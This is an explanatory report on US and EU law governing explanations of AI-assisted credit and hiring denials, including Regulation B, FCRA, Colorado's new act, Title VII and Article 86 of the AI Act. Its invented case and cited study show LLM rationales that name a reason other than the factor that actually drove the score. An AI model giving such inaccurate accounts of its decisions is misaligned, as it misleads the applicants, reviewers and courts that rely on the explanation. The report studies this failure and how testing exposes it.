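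For denials with several grounds, checking whether the stated reasons were correct worked about as well as guessing at identifying explanations that would leave the person denied even after acting on them. The check scored 0.49 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.93 for smaller models' explanations of denials with one ground, where a true reason is all the person needs. Among explanations that fully covered at least one true ground, 37 per cent still offered no recourse.

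LLM judges had the same problem when asked about correctness. They rated 84 to 89 per cent of explanations 4 or 5 out of 5, and those ratings scored only 0.56 to 0.62 at spotting the failure. When asked instead whether the request would succeed if the person changed the facts cited, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B scored 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B scored only 0.67. A deployer should therefore test its judge on cases with known answers before relying on it.

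The five frontier models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, gave recourse in 92 to 99 per cent of denials with several grounds. Open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters did so in 23 to 70 per cent. Performance fell as the number of grounds increased, and the frontier models averaged 84 per cent on denials with four or more.

Telling the model to name every rule behind the denial helped all 14 open models that had room to improve, with gains of 14 to 61 percentage points. But in their longer answers, most of the smaller models also cited more facts that had nothing to do with the denial. A lender that used this prompt for credit notices could fix an omission but introduce a false reason. Asking what the person should change made almost no difference for the three models tested.

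Recourse validity is also a lenient measure, because an explanation passes if any change to the cited facts would lead to approval, even one the explanation never suggests. When the study applied the changes that three smaller models recommended, between 17 and 21 per cent of the explanations led to approval.

The rule systems are simplified, and the cases are combinations of facts rather than a sample of real applicants, so these rates don't predict how often a housing agency's letters would fail. The models were also given the full text of the rules that determined the decision, which many deployers can't provide and which doesn't exist when an LLM makes the decision itself. Without that text, Gemma-4-31B fell from 97 to 58 per cent.

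### What credit law requires

Regulation B requires true principal reasons. For the applicant with a bankruptcy and high debts, "excessive obligations" is a true reason. Adding the bankruptcy makes the list complete, meaning it covers every ground sufficient for denial. Useful advice would also tell her how much to reduce her debts and how long to wait after the bankruptcy.

The law nearly requires a complete set of reasons. A lender that uses a credit scoring system must disclose every principal reason, and a factor that was enough to cause the denial is hard to call minor. If six such factors applied, the lender should probably list all six, even though, under the interpretation, listing more than four is unlikely to help.

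But whether a notice is legally complete depends on what the lender considered. Suppose the lender's software checks for bankruptcy first and stops if it finds one, without checking the applicant's debts. A notice that gives only the bankruptcy then accurately describes the decision. The applicant may wait years for the bankruptcy to stop counting, only to be denied because of her debts. Software that checked every rule would produce a more useful notice, but Regulation B doesn't require lenders to build it that way.

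Regulation B also doesn't require lenders to give advice, or even to say whether a factor was too high or too low. Barocas and colleagues point out that a complex model might favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, so it isn't always obvious whether a higher or lower value would help. A lender that does give advice should test it, because applicants will reasonably expect that following it will lead to approval.

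A lender can also check for an incomplete list of reasons by changing all the listed factors in the file at once and running the model again. If the result is still a denial, something else was enough to cause it. For the four-factor scorecard, setting debt and length of employment to the near-pass averages brings the applicant's score to 205, which is enough for approval, so a list of those two reasons passes. Approval doesn't show that every listed reason is true, because a list of everything in the file would also pass. The lender still has to test each reason separately and in combination with the others.

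## Reasons owed to American job applicants and under Colorado law

Federal law gives rejected job applicants no general right to reasons. A lender must explain why it refused a loan, but a private employer can reject an applicant without explanation or not reply at all. Applicants may still learn something through federal rules on background reports, a few state laws (chiefly Colorado's), or a discrimination suit, which forces the employer to give a reason in court.

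### Notices about background reports

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) covers employers as well as lenders. It applies when an employer uses a *consumer report*, which is information that a consumer reporting agency supplies about someone's credit, character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life to help decide whether to hire them. A criminal record check is a typical example.

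The employer needs the applicant's written permission to get the report. Before rejecting someone even partly because of it, the employer must send a copy of the report and a summary of the applicant's rights, so that the applicant has a chance to point out mistakes. After the rejection, a further notice must:

- name the agency and give its contact details;
- state that the agency did not make the decision and cannot explain it;
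- tell the applicant about the right to a free copy of the report within 60 days and the right to dispute errors.

Neither notice has to give the employer's reason. If a report shows an old conviction and a job that the applicant left off the résumé, the applicant sees both but doesn't find out which one mattered.

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an AI score counts as a consumer report only if it comes from a consumer reporting agency, a company that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people, for a fee, to supply reports to others. An employer that runs its own prompt on the résumés it receives is probably outside the Act, because nobody has supplied it with a report. A vendor that gathers data about applicants from elsewhere and sells employers a score is much closer to meeting the definition.

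Many vendors fall in between, because their software scores only information that applicants and employers provide. They can cite *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019), in which a federal appeals court held that the mortgage company Fannie Mae did not become a consumer reporting agency by licensing software that lenders used to evaluate borrowers.

The CFPB took a broader view in Circular 2024-06, issued in October 2024. It told employers that the FCRA could cover algorithmic scores bought from outside companies, and that a company could qualify as a consumer reporting agency by collecting data about people to train a scoring algorithm. The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with its circulars on credit denials. The statutory definition didn't change, so a court can still reach the same conclusion.

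Two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, made that argument in January 2026 when they sued the hiring software company Eightfold in a California state court. They allege that Eightfold gathers information about applicants from outside sources and rates each applicant's likelihood of success from 0 to 5, without giving the notices the FCRA requires. Eightfold replied that it uses data that candidates chose to share or its customers provided, and that it does not scrape social media. The complaint alone does not prove the applicants' claims, and an employer that uses such a tool should follow the court's rulings.

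If the applicants are right, a rationale that a vendor sends with a score would probably be part of the report, so an applicant would see it before the rejection. The vendor would also have to follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy". An applicant who had led a team could then dispute a statement that she had no supervisory experience. Her dispute would be weaker if the statement were true but had not affected her score, because the report would be accurate about her and wrong only about the reason for the score. She would also be unable to tell that the statement had not affected her score.

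### Which tools Colorado's law covers

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* replaces a 2024 law that never took effect and applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. It covers jobs, lending, housing, education, insurance, health care and public benefits, but exempts many insurers and health-care organisations.

A tool falls under the Act if its output "materially influences" a decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. This threshold is much lower than Local Law 144's. An employer that gives a model's score 40 per cent of the weight and a work test 60 per cent would fall outside the New York law but probably not Colorado's.

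Colorado's Department of Law, which the attorney general heads, adopted rules on 19 November 2026. Staney (2026) quotes the main provisions in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, and notes that the rules were not yet final. If a tool ranks, scores, classifies or recommends a person and the employer looks at the output before or while deciding, the rules presume that the output materially influenced the decision.

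To rebut the presumption, the employer must show that the person who decided independently reviewed substantial information other than the tool's output, and had enough time, authority and expertise to do so. A decision that went against the output also helps. In the rules' example, a hiring manager who reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees the scores can probably rebut the presumption, given evidence of the review, but a manager who just hires the top name on a ranked list cannot.

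The Act excludes tools that a person uses solely to summarise or organise information for human review. An LLM that condenses a résumé without scoring the applicant may therefore be exempt, though the position in New York is less clear. The Act's exemption doesn't cover a recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision, so ending a summary with "a strong fit for the role" could bring the tool back under the Act.

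### What a rejected person must be told

The Act requires less explanation than a credit notice must give. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the deployer must describe in plain language the decision and the tool's part in it. If the logistics firm in the invented case were in Colorado, it could write: "We did not select you for an interview. An AI tool scored your résumé 54 out of 100, and we interview only applicants who score 60 or more." That seems to satisfy the wording of the Act, although the applicant still doesn't know why she scored 54.

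This table combines the Act with the deadlines that Staney reports from the adopted rules:

| What the person can get | When | What the model's rationale adds |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the decision and the tool's role | Within 30 days of the decision | Nothing about the role, which depends on the firm's process |
| Explanation of the person's rights and how to request more information | In the same disclosure | Nothing |
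| Tool's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data used | Within 15 days of a request | At most, a hint about the data |
| Instructions for obtaining personal data and correcting errors | On request | Possibly a pointer to the wrong fact |
| Human review, where commercially reasonable | Confirmed within 10 days of a request, finished within 45 | A claim that the reviewer needs to check |

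A firm that pastes the model's rationale into its disclosure makes matters worse. The Act's wording does not require the firm to say "You lack supervisory experience," and that statement misdescribes a decision that was based on a two-year employment gap.

The Department's first draft of the rules, in August, went further than the Act. According to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*, the draft would have required the disclosure to identify the principal reasons specifically and to reveal any personal data, inferences, scores or missing information that led to the outcome. The Department revised the draft before adopting the rules, so a deployer needs to check the adopted wording before settling on a template.

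Under the August wording, the firm's rationale would fail because it leaves out the gap. Any rationale would have difficulty meeting the "inferences" requirement, since the model may have inferred something it never wrote down, as Karvonen and Marks found when models inferred race from a college.

Lenders have a simpler task because a credit notice that complies with federal law also satisfies Colorado's disclosure duty if it contains what Colorado requires. A lender can add to that notice a short statement that a covered tool materially influenced the decision, and instructions for getting more information.

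A deployer may not have all the information an applicant requests. It has to pass on the tool's details and data sources only to the extent that the developer has given it the information it needs. The Act requires developers to supply that information, but only for tools they marketed, configured or sold for such decisions. An employer that writes its own screening prompt for a general-purpose LLM may get little from the provider. The deployer can also withhold trade secrets, but it must tell the applicant when it does.

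### Correcting the data and reviewing the decision

The Act lets people correct personal data that is factually incorrect or materially inaccurate, but not opinions, predictions, scores or "protected evaluations". Suppose the firm's software created the gap in the applicant's work history by misreading an end date on her résumé as 2022 instead of 2024. She can have the date corrected, but she can't insist that the firm change her score from 54 to 63.

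She first has to find the mistake. If the rationale cited supervisory experience, she would look at a part of the résumé that the software had read correctly. To find the wrong date, she would have to request her data and check all of it.

The rationale itself may contain data the applicant can correct. A statement that she has never supervised anyone is a factual error if she managed eight people. "Her leadership experience is not strong enough" is an opinion, and the Act doesn't require the firm to change it. Firms could have the model write vaguely so that rationales contain fewer correctable statements, but this would give applicants even less information.

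Human review could help the applicant more, because the reviewer can change the decision. The reviewer must be trained and have the authority to make that change, and must consider the available relevant primary evidence and not default to the tool's output. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the principal factors behind the output. The Act's text therefore requires more explanation for the reviewer than for the applicant.

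A rationale isn't a safe source for those factors, because it could mislead the reviewer as it misled the recruiter. A reviewer who knows the gap lowered the applicant's score by nine points can ask whether the gap is real and whether it matters for the job.

Staney reports that under the adopted rules, AI "may not assist" in the review. Having an LLM summarise the file for the reviewer would presumably break that rule. Whether the reviewer could read the original rationale or the results of rerunning the model is less clear. Both describe the output under review, so there is a good argument that they are evidence rather than assistance. Still, a cautious firm would finish any counterfactual tests before the review starts. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) adds that the rules specify when a company can refuse a request for review.

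### Enforcement in Colorado

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. A deployer normally gets 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, but the attorney general need not offer that time for knowing or repeated violations. A firm that kept sending out rationales after its own tests had shown them to be false would risk losing that time, because the violation could count as knowing.

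xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in April 2026 to challenge the earlier Colorado law (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). Staney reports that a court order in the case suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules.

The Department has also said that it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that this promise is undefined and doesn't bind the attorney general. That objection is fair, so a deployer can't assume that an honest mistake in a disclosure is safe from enforcement. The Chamber also asked for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules are published.

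### Notices in Illinois and California

Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring decisions. Under an older Illinois law, employers that analyse video interviews with AI must explain beforehand how the AI works and what general characteristics it evaluates. Neither law requires an employer to tell applicants why it rejected them.

California's privacy regulations come closer, and their duties for these tools also start on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that people can ask how a tool processed their information to produce its output, what the output was and how the business used it. A false rationale would be a wrong answer to that request. But the regulations apply only to businesses above certain size or data thresholds, and only when the tool makes the decision without meaningful human involvement.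 They don't cover the tool if a recruiter understands its output, considers it alongside other information and has authority to change the decision.

### How a discrimination suit tests a reason

An employer that never gave an applicant a reason will have to give one if the applicant sues. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination in employment by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Applicants rarely have direct evidence of a motive, so courts usually follow a sequence of steps from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973):

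1. The applicant shows that she belongs to a protected group, applied for a job she was qualified for and was rejected, and that the employer kept looking for people with her qualifications.
2. The employer produces evidence of a legitimate, non-discriminatory reason for the rejection.
3. The applicant tries to show that this reason is a *pretext*, meaning a cover for discrimination.

The Supreme Court held in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) that members of majority groups who claim job discrimination must meet the same standard as everyone else. The ruling is relevant to LLM screening because Karvonen and Marks found that models mostly favoured women and Black candidates.

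In step 2, *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981) requires the employer to present evidence of its reason, not just a lawyer's argument, and to state the reason clearly enough for the applicant to contest it. The employer doesn't have to prove that the reason was the real one.

The logistics firm can truthfully give as its reason that the applicant scored 54 and the cut-off was 60. A court may find that too opaque to contest, so the firm will want to explain the score. The stored rationale is specific, job-related and dated before the dispute, but using it would commit the firm to a claim that the applicant's expert can disprove by rerunning the model.

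Comparisons with other applicants are another common way to show pretext. If the firm says it rejected an applicant for lacking supervisory experience, but 30 of the 90 people it interviewed lacked it too, the stated reason looks weak. A firm that stores a rationale for every applicant also keeps the records needed for this comparison.

In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the Supreme Court held that a jury may reject the employer's reason and still find no discrimination. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products* (2000), it held that a jury may also infer discrimination from the false reason together with the evidence from step 1. An employer that penalised a gap but cited supervisory experience might therefore win, but the jury would have reason to doubt everything else it says.

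Many courts also ask whether the employer honestly believed its reason, even if mistaken. A recruiter who read the rationale, believed it and rejected the applicant because of it would have a real defence to a claim of intentional discrimination. That defence doesn't apply to the logistics firm, which rejects everyone who scores below 60 whatever the recruiter believes.

### Reasons that change or arrive late

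The reason an employer gives for a decision must be one it had when it decided. In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), four Supreme Court justices wrote that an employer cannot rely on a good reason that "did not motivate it at the time of the decision". *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995) applied the same logic to an employer that found evidence of an employee's misconduct only after firing her. The evidence could limit what the employee recovered, but it couldn't be the reason for the firing.

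Changing the stated reason for a hiring decision can be evidence of pretext. In *EEOC v. Sears Roebuck* (2001), a federal appeals court held that a jury could infer pretext from the different explanations Sears gave at different times for not hiring a Hispanic applicant. A jury could also infer that a late explanation was made up after the decision. An employer can usually add detail to its original reason, but replacing it is risky.

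If an employer asks an LLM to explain an old rejection after a complaint arrives, the resulting document can therefore hurt the employer. Any difference from its earlier explanation looks like a shift in its reasons. The applicant's lawyer could also ask the same model to explain why the firm should have interviewed the applicant, and Veldanda's results suggest that the model would produce a convincing answer.

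The employer also reruns the original model on the original file after the decision, but the rerun measures how the system that made the decision responds to a fact. If the employer can still run the same model under the same conditions, the result can help establish a cause that already existed.

### When the rationale, the recruiter and the rerun disagree

Suppose the model's stored rationale gives a lack of supervisory experience as the reason for rejecting an applicant. Eighteen months later, the recruiter testifies that the covering letter was weak. Reruns of the model show that the letter had no effect on the applicant's score, supervisory experience changed it by one point, and the employment gap changed it by nine. The firm now has three reasons for one rejection, and which one counts depends on how it made the decision.

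If the cut-off decided the case automatically, the reruns are the best evidence of the reason. The recruiter's view of the letter can't be the reason, because the recruiter didn't decide anything. The firm would do best to say early that the score decided the case and that its tests point to the gap. If it defends the rationale until the applicant's expert produces the same tests, the true reason will be the third explanation it has given.

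If the recruiter read the file and made up her own mind, her reason at the time is what matters, and the reruns explain only a score she may have ignored. She might testify that the letter was her real concern and that she pasted in the model's text without thinking. That could be true, but it would contradict the reason she recorded and suggest that the recorded reasons in the firm's other files aren't the recruiters' own either.

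If the person deciding considered the applicant's file but also gave weight to the model's score, her reasons and the explanation for the score both matter. Courts have a rule for people who influence a decision without making it. Under *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), an employer can be liable if a biased supervisor acts with intent to harm an employee and this leads an unbiased manager to fire that person. The rule depends on the supervisor's intent, so it doesn't easily apply to a model that lowers scores for employment gaps.

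Reruns can also help the employer. If repeated runs on the original résumé score between 52 and 56, and the score stays in that range when the woman's name is changed to a man's, that is evidence against a direct effect of sex. This test doesn't address the employment gap, which may affect women more often.

### Disparate impact and the Workday case

An applicant who can show that the penalty for employment gaps excludes far more women than men doesn't need to prove a motive. Under Title VII's disparate-impact rules, the employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if it does, the applicant can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. The model's rationale doesn't help the employer here, because an argument for requiring supervisory experience doesn't justify a penalty for gaps.

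Disparate impact is also central to *Mobley v. Workday*, the best-known American suit over hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says that employers using Workday's platform rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He had no explanation of how the software had assessed him, so he had to rely on circumstantial evidence. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no person had read the application.

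In July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed claims against Workday to proceed on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent, so a vendor as well as an employer may have to defend a tool's results. In May 2025, the judge let the age-discrimination claim go forward as a preliminary collective action, open to applicants aged 40 or over whom Workday's recommendation system allegedly screened out. Workday denies that its tools discriminate and argues that its customers make the hiring decisions. The 2025 ruling did not decide either point, and later rulings could narrow the case or break up the group.

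## Explanations and logs under European Union law

In the European Union, people rejected by a hiring or lending tool often have a stronger claim to an explanation than job applicants in America. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles them to information about decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement. The AI Act adds duties to document, log and oversee high-risk systems, and its Article 86 creates a second right to an explanation. Most of the Act's duties for hiring and lending tools start on 2 December 2027, but it is unclear whether Article 86 has already taken effect.

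### What the provider documents

*AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the AI Act with the changes the EU made in July 2026. Article 11 requires the provider of a high-risk system to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market or into use, and to keep it up to date. Annex IV requires the documentation to include the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and test results.

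The documentation gives the provider's reasons for building the tool in a certain way. Those reasons can't explain why a particular applicant failed, because the provider writes them before anyone applies. The documentation is also meant for the authorities that check the system, not for applicants.

Article 13 requires the provider to give deployers instructions for use that cover the system's accuracy, its foreseeable risks and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps to explain its output. A provider whose tool writes a rationale for every score would presumably describe that feature in the instructions. The instructions must also be correct, so a provider that knew the tool's rationales often omitted decisive factors could not present them as reliable explanations.

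An employer can become a provider without realising it, because under Article 25 a company that puts a general-purpose AI system to a high-risk use becomes the provider of the resulting system. If the logistics firm in the invented case wrote its own screening prompt for a general-purpose LLM, it would probably have to produce the technical documentation itself. It would also need a written agreement with the LLM's supplier covering the information and technical access it needs to comply.

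### What the deployer does

Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. Among other things, a deployer must:

- follow the instructions for use;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system and keep the automatic logs that are under its control;
- tell people that it is using a high-risk system to make decisions about them or to help make them.

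An employer must also inform workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system in the workplace. The logistics firm could do all of this without recording why any one applicant failed. The notice to applicants, like the one under New York's Local Law 144, describes the tool, not their individual results.

Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A private logistics firm that screens résumés does not have to carry out this assessment.

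The assessment describes how the deployer will use the system, which groups it may harm, how people will oversee it and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong. A bank that knew its model's rationales often left out decisive factors would have good reason to list those omissions as a risk, since they would make it harder for applicants to challenge a denial. But the assessment covers groups of people, so it doesn't give a reason for any individual decision.

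### What a log shows

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where a log must record, for example, when each use began and ended and who verified the result. Providers of hiring and lending tools have more freedom in what they log.

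A log entry for the rejected applicant might show that version 3.1 of the tool read application 8817 at 10:42, returned a score of 54 and moved the application to the "rejected" folder. This is useful evidence of what happened, but it does not show why the score was 54.

If the system also logs the text the model writes, the entry will include the sentence about supervisory experience. That entry would be good evidence that the model wrote the rationale at 10:42 and that nobody invented it after a complaint. It would not show that supervisory experience affected the score. A log can support a reason indirectly if it contains everything the firm needs to rerun the decision, but Article 12 doesn't expressly require that much detail.

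### Who can use Article 86

Article 86 covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of" the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The list includes systems for recruitment, credit scoring and many public benefits. Article 86 excludes only those in point 2, which covers critical infrastructure.

The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The second condition depends on the person's own view, so a rejected applicant who believes the tool discriminated against her can ask for an explanation without first proving discrimination, which would itself require the explanation.

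The AI Act is less clear about how much the output must influence the decision. Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center's *The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), a manual for businesses commissioned by an Austrian ministry, takes the view that the output must be relevant to the decision and not play a subordinate role. Recital 171, which explains the purpose of the right, refers to decisions based "mainly" on the output. Article 86 itself doesn't use the word "mainly", and a recital can guide the interpretation of an article but can't override it.

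On either reading, the right can apply when a person makes the final decision. If a recruiter reads the résumé, sees the score of 54 and rejects the applicant largely because of it, the applicant can ask for an explanation. She probably can't if the recruiter decides without an LLM and uses one only to word the letter, because the decision isn't based on the LLM's output. That LLM may not be high-risk either, since the manual gives improving a document's style as an example of a use that can fall outside that category.

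### The role of the system and the main elements of the decision

Article 86 entitles the person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of two things. The first is the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure. The logistics firm would have to explain that the tool read the résumé and scored it out of 100, that the firm rejects anyone who scores below 60, and whether anyone could overrule the score.

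The model's rationale can't supply this information, because the model has no reliable data on how the firm uses the score. If the rationale included "a recruiter will review this assessment", that would only be a guess. The firm has to describe the role from its own knowledge of its process.

The second is "the main elements of the decision taken", which the Act does not define. The better reading is that when a score decides the case, the main elements include the factors that contributed most to the score. A firm could argue that the only main element was a score below 60. But under Recital 171, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, and an applicant can do very little with only a score of 54.

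BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues for an even more detailed explanation, covering the specific data the deployer used, how the deployer used it and how the deployer reached the outcome. BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, has asked for official guidelines because Article 86 doesn't set out these details. This is an advocacy group's view of what the right should include, but its main argument is sound, because an explanation that hides the decisive factor would not help anyone recognise discrimination.

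A model's rationale can supply the main elements only if other evidence supports it. The rationale in the invented case would give the applicant the wrong element. If a recruiter made the decision, the main elements would include the recruiter's own reasons, and the model's rationale might not reflect those either.

### Dates after the 2026 amendment

The EU postponed much of the Act shortly before it was due to apply. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. These sections contain the duties on documentation, logging, instructions, oversight and impact assessments described above. According to the regulation's recitals, the EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not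 ready.

The amendment did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 86 under "Remedies" (Prighter, *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*). The Act's general start date remains 2 August 2026, so on a plain reading the right to an explanation has applied since then. Before the amendment, the Austrian manual and *Zwischen Innovation und Verantwortung* (Stanciu, 2025), a lawyer's presentation on Article 86, both gave August 2026 as the start date.

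There are two arguments that the right has no practical effect yet. The first is that it covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is in a section postponed until December 2027. If no system is legally high-risk before then, nobody can use the right. One reply is that Article 86 refers directly to the systems listed in Annex III, and a court can read that list today.

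The second argument seems stronger. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market or in use before Chapter III's start date only if their design changes significantly from that date. "Operators" includes deployers, and the article makes an exception for prohibited practices but not for Article 86. Read literally, it would deny an explanation to people assessed by any tool already in use. This could continue after December 2027 if the tool's design stays the same, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

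A court might read this rule more narrowly. The recitals describe it mainly as a way to give providers more time and let them keep selling unchanged systems, and explaining a decision doesn't require a new certificate or a redesigned product. Replacing the LLM in a hiring tool might also count as a significant change, and few companies will keep the same model for years.

Published guides don't resolve the question. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from a privacy think tank, confirms that the general start date has not changed but does not mention Article 86. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, from a law firm, lists duties that kept the August 2026 date but does not include Article 86. A careful deployer would answer requests for explanations now, and an applicant would be safer relying on the GDPR where it applies.

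### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Examples in the recitals include the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. An organisation can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

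Article 15(1)(h) entitles a person in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and expected consequences of the processing. The *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data, must provide this information and normally has one month to respond to a request. For a hiring tool, the controller is usually the employer.

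Adding a person to the process does not necessarily take the decision outside Article 22. European data protection authorities hold that human involvement must be meaningful, so a recruiter who approves every score without looking at anything else does not count.

### When another company relies on the score

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided who must give an explanation when one company produces a score and another acts on it. A woman was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in general terms, but treated the details as a trade secret. It also argued that its customers made the decisions.

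The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, the court noted that banks refuse a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low.

Any other result would have left borrowers without an explanation. Matheson's *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR* explains that the agency could have refused to give one because it had not made the decision, and the bank generally wouldn't have had the information.

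The same reasoning could apply to a vendor that scores job applicants with an LLM. If employers nearly always reject applicants with low scores, the vendor may itself be making automated decisions. But the judgment concerned a credit agency that controlled its own scoring. A vendor that processes applications only on an employer's instructions is not a controller, so the employer would still have to provide the explanation.

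### The procedure actually applied

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) sets out what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score that indicated very good credit and told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

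The Austrian court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information was false. It asked whether people are entitled to enough detail to check an explanation, since otherwise a company could provide a false one. An expert advised the court that CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also recommended disclosing a list of other scores from a one-year period so that she could check the information.

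The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list. It held that the controller must explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, so that the person can understand which data the controller used and how. The court found that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be clear enough to satisfy the GDPR. The controller must provide the explanation even when the system is complex.

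Untested rationales may fail the court's test because of the word "actually". The rationale in the invented case is concise and easy to understand, but it describes a principle that the tool barely applied, if at all, so it would fail the test if the firm gave it to the applicant as the explanation of her score.

The judgment may also give an applicant a way to expose a false rationale. The court held that if the score CK received differed from the one the company had actually used, the company would have to explain the difference. It also noted that personal data includes data an organisation generates itself. In *Nowak* (2017), it had held that an examiner's comments on a script were the candidate's personal data. A stored rationale about an applicant is probably her personal data too, so she could normally ask for a copy. If it contradicted the firm's explanation of the score, she could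 challenge the inconsistency.

### Showing how different data would have changed the result

In paragraph 62 of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU suggested that the national court could find this kind of profiling sufficiently explained if the company told CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. A counterfactual test produces this kind of information.

The passage gives an example of what a national court could accept, so providing one counterfactual doesn't guarantee that a deployer complies. It also refers to personal data that the company took into account, so a company could not choose a harmless fact, show that changing it made no difference, and leave the important factors unexplained.

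After testing the rejected applicant's résumé, the logistics firm could write:

> An AI tool scored your résumé 54 out of 100. We reject all applications that score below 60, and nobody reviewed yours. We then ran the tool on edited versions of your résumé. Your score would have been about 63 without the two-year gap in employment, and about 55 with supervisory experience added.

This explanation is short, and every statement about the score comes from a test. It describes the role of the AI system and a main element of the decision, as Article 86 requires. It could be incomplete, because the model read the whole résumé and the firm tested only two changes. The firm should also describe the criteria in its prompt and test other factors that might have mattered.

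The court's reference to the extent of the change suggests that amounts matter. Suppose a lender's LLM rejects an applicant whose debt payments take up 52 per cent of her income. The lender runs her file 50 times at each of several debt levels:

| Debt payments as a share of income | Approvals out of 50 |
|---:|---:|
| 52% | 4 |
| 46% | 12 |
| 43% | 31 |
| 40% | 41 |

The lender can tell her that approval would have become more likely than not at about 44 per cent, which is much more useful than telling her "your debts are too high".

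Randomness makes some decisions harder to explain. If a model denies an applicant a loan but approves her unchanged file in 23 of 50 runs, the denial was largely a matter of chance. That chance is arguably part of the procedure the lender actually applied, so an explanation that mentioned only her debts would be misleading. The lender might not want to admit that chance played a role, which is a good reason not to decide loans with a single run of an unstable model.

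An accurate test can also reveal a second violation. Article 22 generally prohibits solely automated decisions based on sensitive data, such as religion or ethnic origin, unless strict conditions are met. If removing a mention of an applicant's religion changed a denial to an approval, leaving religion out of the explanation would not solve the lender's problem.

### Which right applies

Article 86 applies only to the extent that EU law doesn't already provide the same right. BEUC concludes that if a person can get the explanation under the GDPR, Article 86 doesn't apply, although it also argues that the two laws should complement each other. For the logistics firm, the likely position depends on how it made the decision:

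| How the firm decided | GDPR right to an explanation of the automated decision | Article 86, once it applies to the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Software rejects every score below 60 | Yes | Only for anything the GDPR doesn't cover |
| A recruiter approves the tool's rejections without a real review | Probably | Only for anything the GDPR doesn't cover |
| A recruiter assesses the résumé and gives the score substantial weight | Probably not | Probably |
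| A recruiter decides alone and an LLM words the letter | No | Probably not |

Article 86 therefore matters most in the third case, where a person makes a real decision with help from a model. Even in the last case, the applicant can ask for a copy of her personal data under the GDPR.

The GDPR could require explanations in more cases than the table suggests. Article 15(1)(h) requires information about the logic "at least" in cases covered by Article 22, so some people should arguably receive it in other cases too. An employer that gave everyone the same tested explanation would not need to determine which cases the requirement covers.

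### Trade secrets

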